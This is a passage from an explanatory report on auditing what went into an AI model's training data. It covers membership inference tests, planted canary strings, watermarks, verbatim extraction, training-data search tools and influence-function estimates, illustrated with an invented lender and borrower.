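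Proving a whole training run takes a lot of computation. Allen and colleagues note that training needs orders of magnitude more computation and memory than using a model, as well as far more input data. Developers have therefore started with fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which train a small set of added weights, so they need to prove changes only to those weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds with a small set of added weights and 31 seconds with a set twice the size. Ten thousand steps would take about two days at the faster rate. Checking is much faster than proving, and a laptop verified the final 4.1-megabyte proof in under 0.2 seconds.

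These methods are far from covering pretraining. At 17 seconds for 2,048 tokens, a single machine would take about a century to prove a run of 400 billion tokens like OPEN-1B's, not counting the extra computation needed to prove changes to every weight.

Proving only one property can avoid this, because the work required need not grow with the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed set of weights reaches a claimed score on given texts. It calls this a proof of training, but it proves how the finished model performs. If the texts were a publisher's articles, a good score would be consistent with the developer having trained on the articles themselves or on other sites that quoted or copied them.

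### Where the records begin

All these methods start from a declared dataset, after somebody has made important choices about what to include. The web pages that make up two-thirds of OPEN-1B's data had passed a quality filter, which was a trained classifier. The people whose writing trained that classifier influenced which pages went into the model's training data, but replaying the steps would not identify them.

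A perfect replay also cannot show that the developer obtained the data lawfully. It can confirm that a certain web page entered training at a certain step, but not whether the page's author had agreed. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar point about bias, noting that their audit shows exactly what data went in but does not remove the biases in it.

Suppliers can narrow the gap by keeping their own records. If Bank C stored a hash of every row it delivered, an auditor could compare those hashes with the rows in the lender's training table without reading anyone's details. Even a change of date format would alter a hash, so she would first need to apply the lender's formatting to Bank C's copies. A match would show that the table contains Bank C's version of the row, but Bank A could have sent an identical one.

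Bank C complained that the model that refused Ana on 3 March was trained on data about Bank C's borrowers, although the bank's contract lapsed in January. A signed bill would give the training date and the hash of the training table, and the row hashes would link that table to Bank C. If the lender trained the model in February, it used the data without a contract. If it trained the model in December, the contract permitted that use at the time, and the remaining question is whether the contract let the lender keep using the model after January.

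## Testing whether a source was in the training data

Suppose a publisher believes that a developer trained a language model on its articles, but the developer has lost its records or refuses to show them. The publisher can still query the model. Because training adjusts a model's weights to fit the training data, models tend to predict text from that data slightly better than comparable text that was not in it. Membership inference uses this difference to estimate whether a given text was in the training data.

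### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A membership test gives each text a score. The simplest score is the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts the text well. The test flags a text as training data if its loss falls below a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused texts that it flags. Raising the threshold increases both rates.

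In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues define an accusation of use by a minimum true positive rate and a maximum false positive rate. They treat a model's ability to reproduce a work as a separate question, because a developer can train on a work that the model can't later reproduce.

The share of accusations that are correct depends on how many of the tested works the developer used, as well as on the test's true and false positive rates. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 works, of which the developer used 100. A test with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 10 of the 100 used works and 99 of the 9,900 others, so only about 9% of the publisher's accusations would be correct. If the developer had used 5,000 of the works, the same test would correctly flag about 500 works and wrongly flag 50, and about 91% of the accusations would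 be correct. To reach 90% in the first case with the same true positive rate, the publisher would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 9,000.

### How well the tests work

Measuring these rates requires texts known to be in or out of a model's training data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public. For each kind of text, they chose examples from inside and outside the training data with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A classifier given the texts but not the model could not tell the two groups apart.

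The best of 18 tests reached an AUC of only 0.68. That test, one of the oldest and simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Results varied with the kind of text. The better tests averaged an AUC of 0.90 on one set of purpose-written maths problems, 0.62 on general web pages and 0.50 on academic papers, which is no better than guessing.

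Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched examples with randomly chosen ones. The AUC of individual tests moved by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down. So a membership test may score well only because the texts used in training were a different kind of text from the unused ones.

### Why these tests cannot prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better tests won't solve the problem. To convince a judge, the publisher has to show that the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely flag this article if the developer had trained the model without it. Measuring this rate requires many models trained without the article. The publisher has only one model, doesn't know what else was in the training data, and couldn't afford to repeat the training.

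Auditors usually estimate a test's false positive rate by running it on other articles that the model can't have seen, but this doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly flag the article in question. Zhang and colleagues imagine an article on which the model's loss is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, even when the article is not in the training data. On every other unseen article, the loss is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would appear to have a false positive rate of zero on those other articles, but it would wrongly flag this article half the time.

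Suitable articles for the comparison are also hard to find. Articles published after the developer finished collecting data mention new events and people, so the model may predict them worse than older articles even if it was trained on neither. The publisher could reduce this difference by comparing only articles from just before and just after the cut-off date. But if the developer last visited the publisher's site a year earlier, neither group was in the training data, and the test will miss the older articles that were.

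Some researchers have proposed comparing a published work with unpublished versions, such as earlier drafts. One problem is that drafts are usually less polished. A more serious problem is that publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues suppose that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still predict the text with "Harry Potter" better than the text with "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had trained the model on the books.

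The argument is weaker for small models, because an auditor can train many of them without the disputed data, which the publisher could not do. Suppose the invented lender hands over a table of 150,000 borrowers as its training data and claims that it never trained on Bank C's data. The auditor can train 99 models on that table, each from a different random start, and measure how well each predicts repayment by Bank C's borrowers. If the lender's claim is true, its own model has only a 1 in 100 chance of predicting repayment better than all 99, provided that the lender disclosed its real training procedure.

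### Strings planted before publication

Comparing a published text with withheld versions becomes a sound test if the versions are meaningless and the publisher picks which one to release at random. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could hide a random string, called a canary, in the code of a web page, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. The site makes a list of, say, 1,000 strings, picks one at random and publishes only that one. Later it measures how well the model predicts each of the 1,000.

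If the developer never used the page, the model does not depend on which string was drawn, so the published string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. In general, a test that is positive when the published string ranks in the top *k* of *N* has a false positive rate of at most *k*/*N*. This holds however the model behaves, so the test does not require training another model.

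The site should be able to prove that it made the list and drew the string beforehand, for example by publishing a hash of the list, as in the commitments described earlier. Otherwise it could add strings until the published one came first. The string also has to stay out of other data. If another site copies the page with its hidden code, a high rank shows that the developer used a copy, but not which site's.

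Canaries don't work for articles that are already online, and ranking a canary normally requires the model's output probabilities. A developer may strip hidden code when cleaning web pages, or the string may appear too rarely for the model to learn it. A poor rank is therefore weak evidence that the developer left the page out of the training data.

Watermarking spreads the random signal through the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the text is written with slightly more green words than usual. If a model trained on it also produces more green words, the owner can count them in the model's output and calculate how likely that count is by chance. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green words where about 9 would be expected, and the probability of this happening by chance is 7 in 100 trillion. They report that the method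 can detect training on watermarked text even when that text makes up only 5% of the training data. Five percent is a small share of a fine-tuning set, but very few publishers could supply that much of the text used to pretrain a large model.

### Getting the text back out

The third method that Zhang and colleagues accept is verbatim extraction, in which the publisher gives the model the start of an article and the model continues it word for word. They estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. With 100 prompts and a million equally plausible continuations, the rate would be about 1 in 10,000. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that does not prove that it was trained on that sequence, because hardly any other continuation is plausible. The rate is difficult to estimate for a news article because nobody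 can count the plausible continuations.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measure predictability instead. They run the same prompts on similar text that the model can't have seen and count a result as evidence only if it beats that baseline. If a passage scores higher than all 999 unseen passages, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 1,000. The calculation is the same as for canaries, but it is valid only if the unseen passages are comparable, which is guaranteed when they are drawn at random but not when a researcher chooses them.

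One test of OLMo 2 32B used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 later ones. After reading 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. It did the same for 1.84% of the later passages, about a quarter of that rate, so many short matches needed no memorisation. When the next 50 tokens had to match, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Even the 0.04% was too high, because it came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. A long match is therefore much better evidence than a short one that a passage was in the training data, but it is rarer.

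Prompts can also create false evidence of memorisation. An earlier method was to search for a short prompt that made a model produce a target sentence, and to count success as a sign that the model had memorised it. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from Llama 2 13B. They then got the same model to produce a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

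For whole books, one study compared a book in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Most of that figure comes from passages too improbable for anyone to get the model to produce by sampling, and it depends on how well a single newer book serves as a baseline. A publisher would have a stronger case with the 12.3% of the book that the model would almost certainly reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts.

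Tests found almost no memorisation of *Killer Instinct*, another book in the training data. Failure to extract a text is therefore not evidence that the developer left it out. Even a successful extraction doesn't identify which copy the developer used.

### Pooling weak signals

A publisher usually has thousands of articles, and a test too weak to determine whether any one of them was in the training data may still work on the whole collection. Dataset inference scores every work in the suspect collection and in a similar collection that the developer certainly didn't use, then tests whether the average scores differ.

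If works in the training data score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average than unused works, the difference is far too small to judge a single work. With 50 works in each collection, the expected difference is half its standard error, so chance could easily hide or imitate it. With 5,000 in each, the expected difference is five standard errors, which is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

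*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on four models that generate sound or music. The last column of the table gives the number of suspect samples needed for significance at the 1% level.

| Model | Training data | Best AUC for one sample | Samples needed when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | 4,000 hours | 0.55 | 900 |
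| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.55 | 300 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 music files | 0.52 | 300 |
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.71 | 20 |

Pooling samples worked on all four models, although single-sample tests were close to guessing on three of them. A record company could supply 900 samples, but Proboszcz and colleagues acknowledge that testing most of the models takes more samples than a single artist is likely to have.

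The right unit to test can also be a whole dataset. Developers pretrain general-purpose models for tables on collections of datasets. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a test of whether a particular dataset was in such a collection, without testing its individual rows.

Pooling also amplifies any other difference between the two collections. If a musician's unreleased demos differ from the released songs by a tenth of a standard deviation because the recordings are rougher, 5,000 of each will produce the same five-standard-error result even if the developer never trained on the songs. Proboszcz and colleagues avoided this by using the models' official test sets, which came from the same source as the training data. They urge developers to set aside and publish such sets, because a musician can't easily create one afterwards.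 Without one, Zhang's objection applies to dataset inference as much as to tests of single works.

### Tests for fine-tuning data

Rewording the training text can defeat membership tests, because most of them depend on its exact wording. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection-level test for cases where a developer may have done this, and it needs only the model's answers. In the paper's main example, a developer fine-tunes a model on real doctor-patient conversations from the website HealthCareMagic but claims to have used conversations written by ChatGPT. An existing membership test wrongly rated the ChatGPT conversations as more likely to be the training data, apparently because their simpler text is easier to predict.

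The new test compares the model's answers with the owner's collection in both vocabulary and meaning. The auditor starts with nearly empty prompts, then prompts the model with altered versions of its own answers. Prompting with the owner's text would be unfair, because even a model that wasn't trained on it might imitate it. To report that the collection was used for training, the auditor requires the similarity to be above a set threshold even at the low end of its margin of error. Huang and colleagues report that the test kept working when the developer disguised the data, and that it outperformed existing methods on medical and legal text.

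In a direct comparison of datasets, two sets of HealthCareMagic conversations with no records in common had a similarity of 0.99 out of 1, while the ChatGPT conversations scored 0.59. This helps an owner who doesn't know which records the developer took, but the test detects a kind of data and can't confirm that the developer used any particular record. The margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that the developer lawfully obtained similar conversations from another clinic.

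### Searching the training data for matches

If a developer makes its training data available, an auditor can search it for the source's text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models. The tool finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, which for the largest of these models is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

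The tool is fast because its builders listed every position in the training text in advance, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. Identical passages are therefore next to each other, and the tool can find one much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. Each lookup halves the part of the list left to search, so about 42 lookups are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

The tool finds the longest match starting at each word of the answer, without knowing the match's length in advance. It searches a sorted list for all the text from that word to the end of the answer. That text almost never appears in the data, so the search ends at the place in the list where it would have been. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest beginning with it, so one search per starting word is enough. These searches run in parallel. The tool then keeps the matches that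 are longest and contain the rarest words, and shows up to ten documents for each. The search takes 4.46 seconds on average for an answer of 458 tokens.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the matching document caused the model to write them, and Liu and colleagues warn users against drawing that conclusion. The model might have written the same words without that document, perhaps because they are a common phrase or because other documents contain them. Testing this would require estimating the document's influence or retraining the model without it.

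Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, show that a match often has an innocent explanation. They built a faster version of the tool for processing many answers at once. They also found that sentences that did not appear in full in the training data still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and in one case 49. Longer matches are less likely to be accidental, but they often have many possible sources. In the training data of OLMo 3 32B, the opening of a long match typically appeared in 18 to 71 places, depending on how the researchers prompted the model.

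A model prompted with the start of a known document may reproduce training text from a different document. Barmina and colleagues gave three models the first 50 tokens of training documents. Between 9% and 14% of the continuations contained at least 50 tokens in a row from somewhere in the training data, but only 1% to 2% reproduced the next 50 tokens of the same document.

A source can affect a model even when the tool finds no match. The model can learn a fact from an article and express it in other words, or pick up a preference from lists of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The tool also needs the complete training data and a large index. For OLMo 3, the index took up 52 terabytes and needed 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time.

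Small edits also make a source harder to trace, especially in computer code. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code and randomly renamed some of the variables and functions, as a model might when adapting code for a user. They scored each tool by how high it ranked the original, with 100 for always first and 50 for always second. On fragments of 7 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 26 and their own tool scored 11. Their tool scored higher on fragments of 60 tokens (90 against 44) and 480 tokens (99 against 67).

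OLMoTrace did better on longer fragments, but the improvement was much smaller than it should have been. A longer fragment contains more renamed items, and each one breaks an exact match into shorter pieces that many programs share. The other tool uses a neural network to pick out 100 similar pieces of code, then checks which short strings each shares with the fragment. A new name therefore affects only the strings that contain it. Gurioli and colleagues did not test this second tool on code that a model had rewritten more heavily. They point out that such code may combine patterns from many programs, in which case there is no single original to find.

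## Estimating how much each source counted in training

A search can show that a publisher's article was in the training data, but not whether it affected the model. To measure the effect, an auditor has to compare the model with the one the developer would have had without the article.

### Retraining without the source

The direct way to measure a source's influence is leave-one-out retraining. To find out how much Bank C's borrowers counted, the lender trains a second model on the other three banks' 150,000 records and compares the two models on the auditor's chosen measure, such as Ana's score or the error rate among self-employed applicants. Most faster methods are designed to predict the result of this comparison, and retraining is the standard test of their accuracy.

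One comparison isn't enough, because the starting weights and the order of the records vary randomly between training runs, so two models trained on identical data can give Ana slightly different scores. The auditor should therefore train several pairs of models, one with Bank C and one without, and give both models in a pair the same starting weights. Suppose that in ten pairs, leaving out Bank C raises Ana's score by 0.1 percentage points on average, and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of the average is 0.6/√10, or about 0.19, so the runs aren't good evidence that Bank C affected her score. An auditor who had trained only one pair might have seen a rise of 0.7 points and reported it as an effect of Bank C.

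A single record's effect is usually much smaller, so separating it from the noise takes many more runs. In a check reported in *LoRIF* (2026), researchers removed 50 sequences, one at a time, from the training data of GPT-2, a small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models that each lacked a different one of the 50, for a total of 2,550 runs.

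The comparison also needs a control, because removing a source both shrinks the dataset and changes the mix of the remaining data. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 152 million weights on equal amounts of web text and arithmetic, with the arithmetic in four formats. Once the model could solve 17 of 200 test problems, they continued training, leaving out one format at a time. As a control, they removed the same amount of data at random. They averaged the results over three seeds.

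| Data removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Computer code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

The worked examples were essential, though perhaps partly because they had the same layout as the test problems. Removing the same amount of web text raised the score by 15 problems, but it also raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57%, so the gain doesn't show that the web text was harmful.

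A thorough test is practical for the invented lender, because ten runs on all the data and ten without each of the four banks make 50 runs of a small network. One run of OPEN-1B, the replayable language model described earlier, took 29.5 days on 48 processors. Training it with three seeds on the full data and three without each of its four collections would take 15 runs, or more than a year on the same machines.

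### The influence function, step by step

Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the result of retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s. The derivation below gives the predicted change in some quantity *f*, such as Ana's score, when record *i* is removed from a training set of *N* records.

1. Training has ended at the lowest point of the average loss, where the gradients of all *N* records add up to zero.
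2. Removing record *i* takes its gradient, *g*ᵢ, out of that sum. The remaining gradients no longer balance, so the weights are no longer at the lowest point.
3. The weights move until the slope is zero again. The curvature, *H*, measures how fast the slope changes as the weights move, so the weights have to move by about *H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ/*N*.
4. The gradient of *f*, called *q*, measures how fast *f* changes as each weight moves. Multiplying it by the movement of the weights gives the change in *f*.

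The result, which Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, is

change in *f* ≈ (1/*N*) × *q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

Each factor can make the influence small. If the model already predicts a record perfectly, *g*ᵢ is zero and removing the record has no estimated effect. If the rest of the data strongly constrains a weight, the curvature is high, its inverse is low and the weight barely moves. If the record affects only weights that don't affect Ana's score, *q* is zero for those weights and the estimated effect is again zero.

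### One record and forty records

A model that predicts an average is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose its only weight is the number it predicts for everyone, and it trains on 100 records that average 50. If the loss is half the squared error, the best weight is 50. Each record's gradient is the weight minus the record's value, and the curvature is 1. If the auditor wants the change in the prediction itself, *q* is also 1.

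Removing a record with the value 80 removes a gradient of 50 − 80 = −30, so the formula gives a change of −30/100, from 50 to 49.7. Retraining gives (5,000 − 80)/99, or about 49.697. Suppose instead that one source supplied 40 records averaging 80. Their gradients add up to −1,200, so the formula gives a change of −1,200/100, from 50 to 38. Retraining on the other 60 records gives (5,000 − 3,200)/60 = 30.

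| Removed | Change by retraining | Change by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| One record of 80 | −0.303 | −0.300 |
| Forty records averaging 80 | −20 | −12 |

The formula is almost exact for one record but 40% too low for the source. It divides by 100 because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, which still includes the removed records. In this model, the formula always gives the true change multiplied by the share of records that remain, which is 99% for one record and 60% for the source here. That share would be 75% for a bank that supplied a quarter of the data.

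The formula can also rank the sources in the wrong order. Suppose that ten of the other 60 records come from a second source and average 180, and that the remaining 50 are all zero, so the overall average is still 50. The formula gives −13 for the second source and −12 for the first, but retraining gives about −14.4 and −20, which shows that the first source matters more. A formula derived for single records can therefore mislead an auditor about how much whole sources counted and which counted most.

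### Corrections for whole sources

The formula has done better on real datasets than in this example. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, on five datasets. They removed 1,700 groups of records from each, some as large as a quarter of the data, and chose mostly groups of similar records to make the formula's errors large. The estimates were often far from the true effects and usually too small, but they ranked the groups nearly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where the ranking fails, so an auditor can't assume it is correct.

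The formula was then applied to data from real suppliers. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, a worker's estimated influence was unrelated to how many examples the worker had contributed. In another dataset, labelled by automatic rules, the rules that labelled more examples had more estimated influence, but the more accurate rules did not. Paying by volume would therefore have roughly matched estimated influence for the rules, but not for the workers.

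One correction, the Newton step, recalculates the curvature from the remaining records. In the example of the averages, it divides −1,200 by 60 and gets −20, the right answer. The step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, and Koh and colleagues found it accurate for most of their models. But it requires a new inverse curvature for every source, which is practical for four banks and a small model but not for every website in a language model's training data.

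*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original curvature and adds a term for every pair of records in the group. These terms capture some of the redundancy that a sum of single scores leaves out. For example, the records of two similar borrowers who both repaid are partly redundant. If one of them defaulted, the records complement each other, because together they help the model distinguish borrowers who repay from those who default. In tests on six combinations of dataset and model, the new estimates tracked the results of retraining substantially better than estimates from the ordinary formula.

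The correction does not change the −12, however. It improves the estimate of how a change in the weights affects the quantity being measured, but not the estimate of how far the weights move. Suppose the auditor measures the loss on a new borrower whose true value is 50. The model predicts 50, so the loss is at its lowest point and the ordinary formula gives no change whichever source she removes. The added term gives ½ × 12² = 72, which is closer to the true change of ½ × 20² = 200 but still far too low.

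### Approximations for large networks

The first step of the derivation doesn't hold for neural networks, because training usually stops before the lowest point and there may be many low points. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret the formula as measuring how the trained model would respond to a small change in a record's weight, rather than as directly predicting the result of retraining. The curvature is also too large to compute, because it has an entry for every pair of model weights, or about 4.5 quadrillion entries for their models with 67 million weights. The main methods avoid this problem in different ways.

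| Method | What it compares | How it saves work |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Gradients of the output and the training example, adjusted for curvature | Treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from much smaller matrices |
| TRAK | The same | Compresses the gradients at random before comparing them |
| Trajectory methods | Gradients from the steps at which the model saw the example | Estimates how later steps shrink or stretch a small change |
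| Representation similarity | The model's activations for the output and the training example | Does not estimate the effect of removal at all |

EK-FAC can identify training data that affects what a model learns. Dai and colleagues trained five models on sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 points of grammar. For each point, they set aside the sentences that directly illustrate it and used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained the models without those 60,000 sentences. For every model and every point of grammar, this reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary did. The median difference was 12 percentage points. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary also reduced accuracy less than removing the ones EK-FAC chose. A model can therefore learn something from a source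 that contains no direct example of it.

Trajectory methods follow the training run instead of starting from its end. The one-number model described earlier, which trained on reports of 1 and 6, reached 1.708 after three steps. If the developer had left out the report of 1 at the first step only, the weight would have been 0.1 lower after that step. Each later step would have shrunk this difference by a fifth, to 0.08 and then 0.064. A trajectory method repeats this calculation for every step that used the report and adds up the results, which come to 0.062. Retraining without the report lowers the weight by 0.082, and a ledger of the report's pushes adds up to 0.104. The trajectory estimate is too low because the method removes the report from one step at a time and leaves it in all the others.

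Older trajectory methods assume plain gradient descent, but most developers now use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. At the smallest step sizes they tried, it raised the rank correlation with retraining results from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with about a billion weights. With steps twelve times as large, the Llama figure was only 0.28. When retraining, they removed each example from a single step, so these results don't show how well the method predicts the effect of removing an example from a whole run.

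Errors also build up over long runs. Lee and colleagues traced the loss of a model with 86 million weights back through all 30,518 steps of its training. The numbers in the calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step until they overflowed, and 45% of the scores were useless. Even when the researchers capped the growth, the scores had rank correlations of only about 0.2 with the results of retraining. Over windows of 100 steps in their larger model, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.99. An auditor could reasonably use such a method on a short fine-tuning run, but not yet on a full pretraining run.

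Another method starts with an output and works back to the training texts. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model a little further on an output, once to make it more likely and once to make it less likely. They then look for the training texts whose losses differ most between the two resulting models. This doesn't require a gradient for each training text, and an auditor could apply it to a whole collection by averaging the collection's losses. But the score measures only the size of the difference, so it can't show whether a text made the output more or less likely. The researchers also used retraining to check the method on only four outputs.

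Model size is becoming less of an obstacle. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used four processors to run several gradient methods on models with up to 110 billion weights. But they scored only 512 training sequences in each speed test, while OPEN-1B's training text would make about 780 million sequences of the same length.

### Is the information lost or the method at fault?

When these methods fail on a language model, training may have destroyed the link between source and output, as the addition problem suggests, or the method may calculate the wrong thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark called CATT that helps distinguish these explanations. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same made-up value. The model could have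 learned these facts only from the documents that state them, so a good method should rank those documents first. If *N* documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that the method places in its top *N*.

As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The researchers also added documents worded like the test question but about an irrelevant function, which reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. BM25, a standard search formula that matches words without using the model, did well throughout.

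Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two ordinary features of the calculation. The first is the usual loss for predicting a word, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right word. Its gradient includes the factor 1 − *p*. If the model has learned a fact so well that *p* is 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be under a related loss, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which lacks that factor. The words that state the fact then add almost nothing to the score. The second is that the method averages over the whole document, which dilutes their contribution further because most of the document's words have nothing to do with the fact.

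The fix was to change the loss and count only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The simplest gradient method multiplies the two gradients and ignores curvature. With this method, in one model trained with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added, recall rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with token selection alone, to 0.35 with the new loss alone, and to 1.00 with both. Across six methods and all settings, the combination raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points on average.

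The model's weights were the same before and after the fix, so the earlier failure doesn't show that training had destroyed the information. This counts against the strong claim that addition deletes the link between a source and a prediction. But these methods still take the document as an input and don't recover it from the weights. The benchmark also tests only whether a method can find the documents that state a fact, which BM25 could often do without the model. It doesn't test how to divide credit among 50 documents that state the same fact.

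The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark, where Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered factual accuracy by 8% before the change and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both the new loss and token selection, though token selection made little difference on this benchmark. The right number of tokens to keep varies between datasets, and a real audit has no known answers to tune it on.

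Word matching doesn't always do so well. For *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers corrupted some training examples so that a model learned, for instance, that caciocavallo cheese came from Canada instead of Italy. They then removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for an item and retrained the model. The attribution methods got rid of more of the false answers than the simple baselines did. A method's success on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it will work on an auditor's data.

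### When methods disagree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods with each other on five tasks and seven language models. The methods belong to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model, and shared words. Rankings of the same 1,000 documents agreed little between families, and the correlation between gradient methods and those based on similar meaning was negligible. Even within a family, the rankings agreed only moderately.

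The methods agreed more on an easier task, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Only pairs of methods from the same family consistently exceeded 75% accuracy. Between families, accuracy passed 65% only when one method relied on shared words and the other on similar meaning.

Schoenegger and Roth show that the choice of method can decide the result. They didn't compare the rankings with retraining, so they don't show which method an auditor should believe. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make, which is another reason for auditors to commit to their methods in advance.

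The same method can also give different results on different training runs. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. The pattern for each format, such as worked examples or code, was consistent across runs. For audits, this suggests that a finding about a whole source may hold across runs even when a finding about one of its records would not.

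Counting a source's high-scoring records can still mislead. Worked examples and single facts made up more than twice their normal share of both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks. Their average scores were close to zero, even though removing all the worked examples stopped the model from learning the test problems.

### Joining attribution with interpretability

An ordinary influence function starts from one output, so its top results may share that output's incidental wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a direction in the model's activations that stands for a trait, such as "evil", and replaces *q* with the gradient of the activation in that direction. In one example, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. The ordinary method picked out training examples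 about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the new one picked out examples about crime, conspiracy theories and slavery.

The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning models on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice, then removing the examples that each method ranked highest and retraining. Removing those chosen by concept influence reduced the trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. A much quicker filter compares each example's activations with the chosen direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while concept influence took 1,170 seconds. However, the filter sometimes failed completely on examples of faulty mathematics, which look nothing like the evil answers that training on them can produce.

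The quick filter did best on a real collection of conversations. A model trained on the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest was as capable as one trained on everything, and its harmfulness score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. The filter is therefore useful for choosing data, but it provides weaker evidence in an audit because it measures how strongly an example expresses a trait and doesn't estimate what removing the example would do.

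Kowal and colleagues also group training examples by the internal features they activate, but these groups correspond to subject matter rather than supplier. Chen, Luo and Pan similarly traced parts of a model to training samples in their work on induction heads, described earlier.

Some developers build citations to training text into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which can show the training passages most similar to any part of its answer. A small network translates the model's internal state into the format of an index of about 11 billion passages, and a search returns the nearest ones. When the researchers used passages from the index as queries, the top ten results included the passage itself 96.8% of the time.

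That figure measures the search, not the passages' influence on the answer. Madsen and colleagues consider the curvature calculation infeasible at their scale, and they call the retrieval a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account". If Steerling-8B cites a publisher's article, the auditor has good reason to test the article's effect but can't yet report that it shaped the answer.

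### A procedure for estimating influence

An auditor with access to the weights and training data could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the sources, the quantity to measure and the methods before computing any scores. For a small model, go straight to retraining.
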